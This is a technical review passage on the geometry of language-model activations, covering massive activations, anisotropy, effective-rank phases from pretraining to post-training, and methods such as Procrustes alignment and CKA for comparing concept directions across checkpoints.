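Outlier dimensions are unusual across many tokens, whereas massive activations are enormous values on a few tokens, typically the first in the sequence or a delimiter such as a full stop. These values hardly depend on the rest of the text. Sun and colleagues described massive activations in 2024, defining them as values that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. The two phenomena can overlap. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that in models with strong massive activations, the mean activation is concentrated on the same coordinates.

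In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations through the training of Pythia, a family of nine open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint and layer, they divided the largest activation by the median and averaged this ratio over ten text sequences. Massive activations were absent at the start of training. In the middle layers, the ratio climbed along a roughly logarithmic curve until training ended at step 143,000. In the first few and last few layers, it rose quickly, peaked within about the first 60,000 steps and declined. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the largest.

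A researcher who looks at only one layer could conclude that outliers grow throughout training or that they fade, depending on the layer. The curves are smooth enough for a five-parameter formula to fit them with an average R² of 0.984, so a sudden jump at a stage boundary would stand out.

Few studies have looked for global changes in representations between training stages. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, measured the largest activation in 27 checkpoints of recent models. It ranged from under 200 in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Differences between training stages were far smaller. In Ling-mini, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, it stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5B model, rose by 0.5% in the 7B model and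 fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32B model. The change after instruction tuning was mainly in late layers, so a study of the middle layers might miss it.

One massive activation can ruin an estimate of effective rank. Suppose a text has 511 ordinary tokens, with activations of length 1 at right angles to each other, and a first token whose activation has length 1,000. RankMe is about 510 for the ordinary tokens alone, but about 1.01 with the first token included. Subtracting the mean barely helps.

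Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' activations, the largest axis accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In two Pythia models, the first token's activation grew and the entropy of the spectrum fell at around step 1,000. To test the cause, they removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

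A collapse in effective rank early in training can come from the first token position alone. *Tracing the Representation Geometry* largely avoids this problem by using only the last token of each sequence. A study that pools all tokens should compute the spectrum with and without the first token.

### Token frequency, self-attention or the measure

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. The oldest main explanation is token frequency. Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021) argued that the loss function keeps pushing down the scores of incorrect tokens. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so they get nearly the same push at every step and drift in a common direction. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean made the space almost perfectly isotropic, as their account predicts.

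Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that should avoid the problem. Models that read and predict characters or bytes have no rare word pieces, but in some layers they were at least as anisotropic as ordinary models. All the speech models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image models built from convolutions instead of attention were isotropic. They suggest that training favours sharp attention, in which each token focuses on a few others, and that a shared drift in the vectors used to compute attention helps produce this sharpness.

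Their results show that rare word pieces can't be the only cause. The evidence that self-attention is a cause is less complete, since one of the image transformers, MiT, was isotropic, and characters and bytes also differ greatly in frequency. In several models, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT, average cosine didn't track the length of the mean across layers, so a shared drift may not explain all of the anisotropy. Earlier work had found less anisotropy in models whose tokens can attend in both directions, but *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that switching Sheared-Llama 1.3B to that kind of attention raised its average similarity.

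Timkey and van Schijndel draw a third conclusion, that anisotropy is an artifact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. This conflicts with the other two less than it seems to, because the outlier coordinates still need a cause. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) cites work from 2022 that links their emergence to token frequency.

Recent evidence supports a role for token frequency but is not conclusive. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints in Pythia and SmolLM2, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. In two EuroBERT models, trained with a different objective and more balanced multilingual data, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues also found that gradients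 were unusually strong along the directions that activations already occupied, which could make dominant directions grow further.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models, systematically varying the settings. Larger batches and stronger weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. They suggest that frequent tokens dominate the updates when batches are small, and also mention the optimizer as a suspected cause. The effective rank of the final-layer activations varied much less, so results for the matrix don't carry over to activations.

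Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing these measures only between models trained with matched settings. Training settings differ between stages by design, as they do in Olmo 3, so a change in effective rank at a stage boundary wouldn't by itself show that the new data had reorganized the model's representations.

### Which measures to report together

For concept directions, the form of the anisotropy matters more than its origin, and the basic measures distinguish a longer shared mean from uneven stretching only in combination:

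| Measure | Responds to | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean | A growing shared vector; rescaling of the whole space | Variance concentrating on a few axes |
| Average cosine | A shared vector growing relative to the individual parts | Rescaling of the whole space |
| RankMe and decay exponent | Variance becoming more or less even | A vector added to every activation; rescaling of the whole space |
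| Largest coordinates | Outlier dimensions and massive activations | Changes spread thinly over many coordinates |

If average cosine rises while RankMe stays flat, the activations' shared mean has probably grown. If every activation's length changes by the same factor while average cosine and RankMe stay the same, the space was rescaled. When RankMe falls, researchers should recompute it without the first token and then without the few largest coordinates. If RankMe recovers, outliers caused the fall. Otherwise, the variance has become more concentrated across the space as a whole. Researchers should report average cosine before and after removing the largest coordinates, and they should report the length of the mean alongside the typical distance of activations from it.

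Nearly all of these checks can miss a rotation of the whole space about the origin, because such a rotation preserves every length, every eigenvalue, and every cosine between two activations at the same checkpoint.

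## How the whole space expands and contracts from pretraining to post-training

During pretraining, a language model's loss falls almost steadily, but the effective rank of its representations falls, rises and then falls again. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found this pattern in two families of open models (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*). They attribute it to token frequencies, the model's number of dimensions and the loss function. If they are right, the whole space can expand and contract for reasons unrelated to any particular concept, and concept directions may turn as a side effect.

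### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens, through checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. They kept only the final-layer activation of each sequence's last token and computed RankMe and the decay exponent from these activations.

In the first phase, while the learning rate is still rising to its peak, RankMe drops sharply. The model's output in this phase is repetitive and unrelated to the context, as OLMo 2 7B's was at step 1,000. RankMe then grows two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase that follows, variance concentrates along the main axes again and RankMe falls. OLMo 2 7B expanded and compressed again later in pretraining, so the three-phase description is a simplification. The overall pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, in Pythia models below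 a billion parameters, and with other datasets, sample sizes and sequence lengths.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, estimated how many dimensions the tokens of a single document vary along in Pythia 1.4B. This number also dropped early in training and then recovered, which gives some independent support from a different measure. They had discarded the first few tokens of each document and any others with extremely long activation vectors, so massive activations are unlikely to have caused the drop.

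### Memorization and question answering

Li and colleagues compared each phase with what Pythia models could do during it. To measure memorization, they used an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training corpus and counts what came next. On TriviaQA, a trivia question dataset, the longest match was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. So if a model's probabilities rank answers in the same order as the ∞-gram model's, it has mostly learned short phrases.

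This agreement rose as RankMe grew, peaked towards the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or fell slightly. SciQ accuracy improved during both expansion and compression. TriviaQA accuracy stayed low until the agreement levelled off, then rose steeply, mostly during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and long-range dependencies during compression.

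The timing fits, but TriviaQA mainly tests factual recall, and the RoBERTa study by Liu and colleagues had already found that facts take longer to learn than grammar. The model might therefore learn facts late however the spectrum changes. Li and colleagues also report correlations of −0.62 to −0.89 between RankMe and SciQ accuracy across the checkpoints of six models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that trend over the same training run will correlate. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

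Such a correlation has failed before. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn to play Atari games from recorded play. With one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, networks with higher effective rank scored better. The relationship disappeared, and in some games almost reversed, when the study included more models and a wider range of settings.

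### Effective rank in post-training

For post-training, Li and colleagues used Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with public checkpoints. RankMe rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, and fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Li and colleagues attribute the rise during DPO to its loss, which has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Earlier work had linked contrastive training to a similar expansion in image models.

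In the first of two experiments connecting these changes with behaviour, Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out examples from that dataset, but their loss on a second chat dataset, AlpacaFarm, stopped improving or got slightly worse. The researchers also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge the two versions against each other. The Anthropic version's win rate fell from 14% for early checkpoints to 9% for late ones. Later checkpoints had higher RankMe, which Li and colleagues link to greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data. But these checkpoints had also trained on far more text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of rank.

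The second experiment used competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. The drop in RankMe therefore came with less varied solutions, as one might expect if the model was concentrating on fewer approaches.

The post-training results come from one recipe, in which the data, the objective and the learning rate all change between stages. The results also depend on the measure used. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) measures the strength of connections between a model's components and reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics made activation patterns more diverse.

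*GRRR* (2026) covers 29 post-training steps, including SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and finds that the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed. Activations can still change when these values stay fixed, because their spread also depends on which directions each layer stretches. Suppose two layers in a row each double one axis and leave the other alone. If both double the first axis, inputs with equal variance on both axes produce outputs with variances in the ratio 16 to 1, and RankMe is about 1.25. If training turns the second layer so that it doubles the other axis, the output variances are equal and RankMe is 2, although each matrix still has the singular values 2 and 1.

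SFT is also the stage in which Maruyama and Pace saw Olmo 3's harmfulness directions turn most. An expansion of the whole space could have contributed, but a change in RankMe doesn't show which axes gained variance, and there is evidence that SFT changes specific behaviours as well. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) located small subspaces associated with repetition and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. SFT moved these subspaces substantially, while reward-based training mostly left them in place and changed how the model used them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a similar contrast, with many features unique to the SFT model and few unique to the model trained with reinforcement learning. Effective rank can therefore rise in the same stage in which particular concepts change.

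### A toy model with no concepts

To find out what produces the phases in pretraining, Li and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse. Each training example has an activation vector f, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector w. A token's score is the dot product f · w, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts all the vectors to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is also the loss used to pretrain language models.

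Suppose there are four tokens and the untrained model gives each a probability of 0.25. For an example whose correct next token is A, one update with learning rate η changes the vectors as follows:

f → f + η (0.75 w_A − 0.25 w_B − 0.25 w_C − 0.25 w_D)

w_A → w_A + 0.75 η f

w_B → w_B − 0.25 η f, and likewise for C and D

The activation and the correct token's vector move towards each other, while the wrong tokens' vectors move away from the activation. If token A is correct in seven of every ten examples and each of the other tokens is correct in one, A's vector gets seven large pulls and each of the others gets one. The model therefore learns frequent tokens first.

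Li and colleagues then proved two results about the axes of this space. If the activations and the token vectors start with matching axes and matching singular values, they keep them. Each singular value σ also changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

|dσᵢ/dt| = η |gᵢ| σᵢ

Here gᵢ depends on the remaining prediction errors along axis i, so an axis that is already large tends to absorb more of what the model learns next.

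Proportional growth alone doesn't lower the effective rank. If singular values of 4 and 2 both grow by 10%, they become 4.4 and 2.2, and their shares of the variance stay the same. For the space to compress, the larger axis must also have a larger gᵢ. The evidence for this comes from a simulation, not from the proof.

The simulation goes through the phases in order. First, the examples and vectors of the frequent tokens separate from the rest, and the axes align. Next, the space expands as the model becomes more confident about the frequent tokens, which raises the effective rank. Finally, the rare tokens begin to separate. No unused dimensions are left, so they share the axes that the frequent tokens already occupy. After about 200 steps, the largest axis grows relative to the second and the effective rank falls.

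Li and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Token frequencies | Dimensions | Loss | Effective rank after the initial phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Fewer than tokens | Cross-entropy | Rises, then falls |
| Equal | Fewer than tokens | Cross-entropy | Keeps rising |
| Skewed | Three for four tokens | Cross-entropy | Keeps rising |
| Equal or skewed | As in the other runs | Squared error | Rises and soon levels off |

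Three dimensions are enough to express any prediction over four tokens, because adding the same number to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities. With squared error and skewed token frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent tokens.

Real language models meet all three conditions. Word frequencies are highly skewed, vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more while activations have only a few thousand dimensions, and pretraining uses cross-entropy. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a separate argument that the shortage of dimensions matters in training. It proves that updates through a narrow output layer typically can't match the change in scores indicated by the loss.

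The toy model's representation space expands and compresses even though its tokens have no meaning, so no group of them stands for harm, truth or French. This is the best argument for a global cause of the phases. Such a cause could also rotate many concept directions at once, because expansion and compression scale the axes unequally.

The toy model shows that the space can expand and contract without meaning, but not how much meaning contributes in a real model. Li and colleagues excluded concepts by giving every example an input at right angles to all the others, so the model can't detect that two contexts are related. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a comparably simple model that represents which contexts share next tokens. Its largest singular values correspond to broad semantic distinctions, which the model learns before finer ones. So in a real corpus,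 the dominant axes may carry concepts, and a change in the spectrum can partly be a change in meaning.

The conditions may not be necessary outside the toy model either. Gulcehre and colleagues studied game-playing networks that had no vocabulary and trained on a different kind of loss. The effective rank of these networks also collapsed at first and then rose, and in some runs it collapsed again.

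### Removing and keeping the top directions

OLMo 2 7B answered SciQ questions almost as well without the ten axes of highest variance, but failed with only those ten. Li and colleagues got similar results for other models:

| Model | All axes | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
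| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |

With only its top ten axes, Pythia 1B did no better on SciQ than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 0.25 because each question has four options. Removing those ten axes and keeping the rest made no real difference to its accuracy. The removal result is more informative, because keeping only ten axes discards nearly the whole space, and ten axes chosen in any other way might have done just as badly.

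These results limit what a change in effective rank can explain, because the top axes strongly affect RankMe but are mostly unnecessary for this task. Suppose one axis has a variance of 50 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each. RankMe is then about 14. If the variance of the large axis doubles, RankMe falls to about 7, although the other fifty axes haven't changed. A concept direction that lies entirely within those fifty wouldn't turn at all. To link a concept's movement to the compression of the space, a researcher has to check how much of the concept's direction lies along the axes that changed.

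### Rank collapse and task learning in small transformers

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) argues that the early collapse reflects the tasks a model is learning. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as copying digits, to ones that took the models much longer to learn, such as addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Billa computed RankMe separately on each task's examples, using singular values rather than covariance eigenvalues. A task counted as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints.

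In every model, RankMe collapsed for all eight tasks within about the first 1,000 steps and later recovered. The final layers collapsed most. In the 1.8-million-parameter model, for example, RankMe on remainder problems fell to 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. Linear probes could find the correct output token in the activations before the model could do the task. In the smallest model, the probes improved 3 to 11 times as much in the deeper layer as in the shallower one for addition, multiplication and sorting. Because the probes improved more in the layer where RankMe fell further, Billa concludes that the collapse reflects "task-relevant representational commitment, not generic dimensionality reduction".

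A match in layer and time isn't enough for that conclusion, because both effects could have a common cause. Billa suggests one: the loss is computed at the output, so the layers nearest to it receive the strongest gradients and adapt first. Strong gradients could both collapse the final layers and make task information easier to read there, without either depending on the other.

The match in layer is also less close than it seems, because the two sets of layer-by-layer results come from different models. The probe results come from the smallest model, which has only two layers, while the evidence for the collapse comes from four larger models with 4 to 12 layers.

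The collapse came at nearly the same point for every task, as one would expect from a global cause, even though the models learned the tasks anywhere between step 100 and step 56,000. At every model size, RankMe reached its lowest point before the model learned each of the hard tasks. This order is almost guaranteed, though Billa stresses it, because the collapse is over within about 1,000 steps and hard tasks are defined as those that take thousands. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the collapse didn't predict which one a model would learn first.

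The probe scores are also hard to interpret. In the 25-million-parameter model, the last checkpoint before it learned medium-difficulty addition got 49% of whole answers right, while the probe identified 83% of individual answer tokens. Much of that gap may come from the difference in scoring, since a model that got each of three digits right 83% of the time, independently, would get only 57% of whole answers right. For the task of comparing two numbers, the same model's last checkpoint before success was the untrained one, and a probe on its random weights still reached 97%.

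The best evidence for Billa's reading is that the representations collapsed to different depths on different tasks. On remainder problems, RankMe fell to a minimum of about 2 in models of all six sizes, which fits the fact that remainders can be arranged on a circle, which needs two dimensions. But the models reached that minimum early, a few thousand steps before they learned medium-difficulty remainders, so they probably hadn't arranged the remainders that way by then. The small range of possible answers might explain the minimum equally well.

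Billa also froze one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed it, and Billa doesn't treat the result as reliable causal evidence. Freezing a layer also stops it from learning anything else during those steps. A better test would add a ninth task with random answers. If RankMe collapsed just as far in the same layers for that task, the collapse couldn't reflect the learning of a rule, because random answers don't follow one.

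The checks on Pythia also point to a global cause. RankMe fell by 50 to 90% on all seven of Billa's standard sets of prompts, reaching its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on each. On an eighth task, a logical deduction puzzle, Pythia 2.8B's RankMe also reached its minimum early, at step 32, although the model learned the task only tens of thousands of steps later.

A collapse like this may not recur when a trained model enters a new stage. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two models trained on time series, one starting from random weights and the other from a pretrained language model. Effective rank collapsed in all 28 layers of the first model. In the second, it fell in the early and late layers and rose in the middle ones. The second model's average effective rank fell only moderately on time series but sharply on text, so the measured size of a global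 change can depend heavily on whether the test data is the old kind or the new.

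## Removing shifts, scaling and rotation that all concepts share

To test whether a training stage rotated the whole space, a researcher can estimate the rotation from text unrelated to the concept, then check whether that rotation predicts the concept's new direction. The same fit removes shifts and uniform changes of scale. Uneven stretching is harder to remove, and a map flexible enough to remove it can distort the directions being compared.

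### What each change does to each measure

| Measure | Shift | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two activations | Usually changes | Same | Same | Usually changes |
| Difference-of-means direction | Same | Same | Turns | Usually turns |
| Length of the difference of means | Same | Multiplied by the scale | Same | Usually changes |
| Angles between concepts | Same | Same | Same | Usually change |
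| AUROC of the old direction | Same | Same | Can fall to chance or below | Can change |
| AUROC of a recomputed direction | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| CKA between the checkpoints | 1 | 1 | 1 | Usually below 1 |

The entries for directions follow from one line of algebra. Write the change as h → Ah + m, where h is an activation, A is a matrix and m is the shift. Both class means go through the same map, so the new difference of means is

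(Aμ₁ + m) − (Aμ₀ + m) = A(μ₁ − μ₀).

Subtracting one concept's vector from another's cancels any shift they share. Scaling by a positive factor c multiplies every difference by c without changing its direction, and rotation preserves lengths and the angles between concepts. Uneven stretching scales each axis by its own factor, so a concept keeps its direction only if the factor is the same for every axis along which it has a nonzero component.

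AUROC depends only on how a direction w ranks the prompts. If a change turns each activation h into Ah + m, the old direction gives it the score w · Ah + w · m. The term w · m is the same for every prompt, so a shift changes the best cut-off but not the ranking. After a rotation R, a recomputed direction gives the old scores, since Rw · Rh = w · h, whereas the old direction may rank the prompts no better than chance. If the axes are stretched, the recomputed direction weights each axis by the square of its stretch factor, so a noisy axis stretched to three times its length counts nine times as much. The AUROC can then fall even though a probe with freely fitted weights could do as well as before.

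Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two whole sets of activations from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let the rows of X and Y be the activations of the same inputs at two checkpoints, with each checkpoint's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

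where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between two tables, one per checkpoint, that list the dot product of every pair of inputs. Subtracting the mean removes a shift, a rotation leaves every dot product as it was, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number.

If four activations lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), tripling the first axis gives a CKA of 40/√(8 × 328), or 0.78, between the original and stretched activations. Stretching that axis by only 10% gives 0.996. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, proves more generally that mild stretching changes CKA only slightly.

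### Fitting the map and carrying a direction through it

The researcher runs neutral text through both checkpoints and records the activations at one layer, xᵢ at the earlier checkpoint and yᵢ at the later one. Subtracting the means x̄ and ȳ removes the shift. The scale c and rotation R are then the ones that minimize

Σ ‖cR(xᵢ − x̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ)‖².

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The researcher computes the matrix Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ and its singular value decomposition USVᵀ. The rotation, which may include a reflection, is R = UVᵀ. The scale is the sum of the singular values in S divided by Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

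The researcher then applies R to the old concept direction d and compares the result, Rd, with the direction computed afresh at the later checkpoint. The fit excludes the concept prompts. It should also exclude some of the neutral text, so that the researcher can test how well the map predicts activations it wasn't fitted to.

In the earlier example of a plane that turns by 90 degrees, this procedure raises the cosine between the old and new harmfulness directions from 0 to 1. In the example where only the harmless centroid moved, the representations of neutral text would not move, so the fitted rotation would do nothing and the cosine would remain at 0.1.

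Real results will fall between these extremes. Suppose the harmfulness directions before and after SFT have a raw cosine of 0.40, which alignment raises to 0.95. Control concepts unrelated to harm average 0.94 after alignment. The map therefore accounts for about 90% of the new harmfulness direction's squared length (0.95²) and about 88% for a typical control (0.94²). With the map's effect removed, harmfulness moved no more than the controls did, so its move was shared with them.

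If alignment had raised the cosine only to 0.70, the map would account for 49% of the new direction and leave 51% unexplained. A typical control leaves about 12%, so roughly 39 of the 51 points, or three-quarters, would be specific to harmfulness. This subtraction is approximate because the controls differ from one another and every direction contains sampling noise. A researcher can estimate the noise by splitting the prompts in half, computing a direction from each half at the same checkpoint, and comparing the two.

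Lengths need the same correction. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) divides the length of each difference of means after fine-tuning by its length before, and finds that SFT shortened several directions for alignment concepts while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards largely preserved them. But if the shared scale factor c is 0.8, every direction should shrink to 80% of its old length. A direction that went from 5 to 3 would be two-fifths shorter than before, but only a quarter shorter than the length of 4 expected from shared scaling.

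Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested a map of this kind on a harder problem, transferring probes between six models from four families. They fitted each rotation on 600 sentences from a question-answering dataset. On tasks such as recognizing unsafe prompts, the transferred difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes built on the target model.

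Transfer was worse for sycophancy, where a prompt's label depended on whether the target model changed its answer to suit the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of that drop to differences between the models' labels. Defining refusal by which prompts each checkpoint refuses would cause the same problem, so the labels should stay fixed across checkpoints.

A rotation transforms probes and steering vectors in the same way, but stretching transforms them differently, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains. A steering vector is a displacement, so it is transformed by the map from the old space to the new one. A probe must give each transformed activation the same score as before, so it is transformed by the transpose of the reverse map. If the first axis triples, a steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (3, 1),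 but a probe of (1, 1) becomes (1/3, 1). The cosine between the two results is only 0.6.

### Whether a rotation is the right map

The training objective does not guarantee that two models, or two checkpoints, differ only by a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that cross-entropy determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate. A rotation is enough if and only if the dot products between the inputs' representations are the same in both models, and in practice they are approximately the same. Across several kinds of model, a fitted rotation recovered 81% to 92% of the best linear map's steering effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) likewise finds that separately trained copies of small transformers differ by a rotation, and recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another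 copy.

Checkpoints from a single run inherit their coordinates from earlier ones, unlike separately trained models, so a natural baseline is no rotation. If a fitted rotation predicts activations on held-out neutral text no better than a shift and scale alone, there is no evidence that the space rotated. If it does predict them better, the rotation is a finding about training and belongs in the results. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning rotates the main subspaces of the weight matrices, and that penalizing this rotation also keeps the average activations closer to the base model's. This gives some reason to expect a rotation at SFT, although rotations inside individual weight matrices need not add up to a rotation of the residual stream.

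Removing the rotation also discards a little information. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), the individual axes of different models matched with an average score of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

### Overfitting and the choice of neutral text

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free parameters, while 600 activations supply only about 2.5 million numbers. If the 600 activations at each checkpoint all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, some rotation maps the first set exactly onto the second, even if the researcher shuffles which sentence goes with which. Real activations are less regular, but a good fit on the text used for fitting is still weak evidence that the checkpoints differ by a rotation. The researcher also needs to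 test the rotation on held-out text and compare the result with a shuffled control.

The fit also doesn't determine how to map directions in which the neutral text doesn't vary. After centring, 600 activations span at most 599 dimensions. Suppose a concept direction has a component of 0.8 inside that span and 0.6 outside it, and training only rotates the space. Alpman and Altun's version of the map drops the outside part, so the aligned cosine would be 0.8 instead of 1, and the missing part would look like a concept-specific change. Their high AUROCs don't rule this out, because an imperfect direction can still rank prompts well.

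Adding text about the concept's subject would fill the gap, and Alpman and Altun found that unlabelled text from the test domain improved transfer slightly. In a study of training stages, however, the fit would then include the concept's own movement, so the map could absorb the change the researcher is looking for. Broad text is safer, and when Alpman and Altun drew their sentences evenly from four domains, AUROC on an unfamiliar set of prompt-injection attacks rose by 0.10.

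The procedure minimizes squared distances, so massive activations can dominate the fit, just as they dominate effective rank. Researchers should leave out the affected tokens, or at least fit the map with and without them.

### Whitening and other flexible maps

Whitening is the usual way to remove uneven stretching. It rescales the activations to have a variance of 1 along each of their main axes. If the checkpoints differ only by stretching along those axes, whitening both removes the difference.

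But whitening also magnifies the axes on which the activations hardly vary, where noise can outweigh real signal. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 on one axis and 0.01 on another. Whitening divides the first by 10 and multiplies the second by 100. An error of 0.01 in a class mean on the small axis then counts as much as a real difference of 10 on the large one. If there are fewer activations than dimensions, some axes have no measured variance, and whitening is impossible without an arbitrary correction.

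Alpman and Altun found that ridge regression, small neural networks and maps with whitening all fitted the neutral text better than a rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences. But probes carried over with these methods worked less well than those carried over with a rotation. They attribute this to the maps shrinking some axes much more than others, which distorts the concept directions.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between any two representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Fitting an unconstrained linear map has the same problem. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 inputs, the map can match almost any set of activations to any other, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that two representations are similar.

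In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compare a rotation with a more flexible map for aligning models. They trained 40 small models, some only on English and others on English plus a second language, and aligned pairs of them using 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and subtracted the variation between English-only models trained with different random seeds. With the rotation, the remaining difference averaged 0.386. The flexible map fitted the common words better, with an error of 0.030 per word instead of 0.041, but left a larger difference of 0.580 on the other concepts.

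Mukherjee and colleagues also refitted the rotation on a different set of representations and got 0.386 again. This was inevitable because their measure uses dot products between concepts and contrasts within each model, which no rotation can change. The repeated result is therefore not the sign of robustness they take it to be. It also follows that relations between concepts can be compared across checkpoints without fitting any rotation, which avoids the overfitting problem. But such a comparison can't show whether a direction from one checkpoint would still work as a probe or steering vector at the other.

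### CKA, outliers and ordinal measures

CKA between two checkpoints can be low even when the change is not global. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two generated clusters of 10,000 points. Moving one cluster as a block soon brought CKA below 0.2, although both clusters kept their shape and stayed separate. In an image classifier, moving a single point out of 10,000 far enough could also lower CKA drastically.

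A concept-specific change may move only a subset of the representations. If SFT pushed all harmful prompts away from other text in one direction, CKA could drop sharply even though nothing else had changed. Davari and colleagues also trained networks so that the CKA scores between their layers formed pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, while accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

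A high CKA can also hide the loss of a concept, because the axes with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 on one axis and 1 on the axis that carries the concept. If training replaces the values on the concept axis with unrelated noise of the same size, CKA is still 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though the concept has vanished.

Small samples inflate the score as well. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for random, unrelated data. With n inputs and d dimensions at both checkpoints, it reduces to

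CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1).

For 1,000 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.80. They recommend debiased CKA, which stays near 0 for such data, along with shuffled and random controls.

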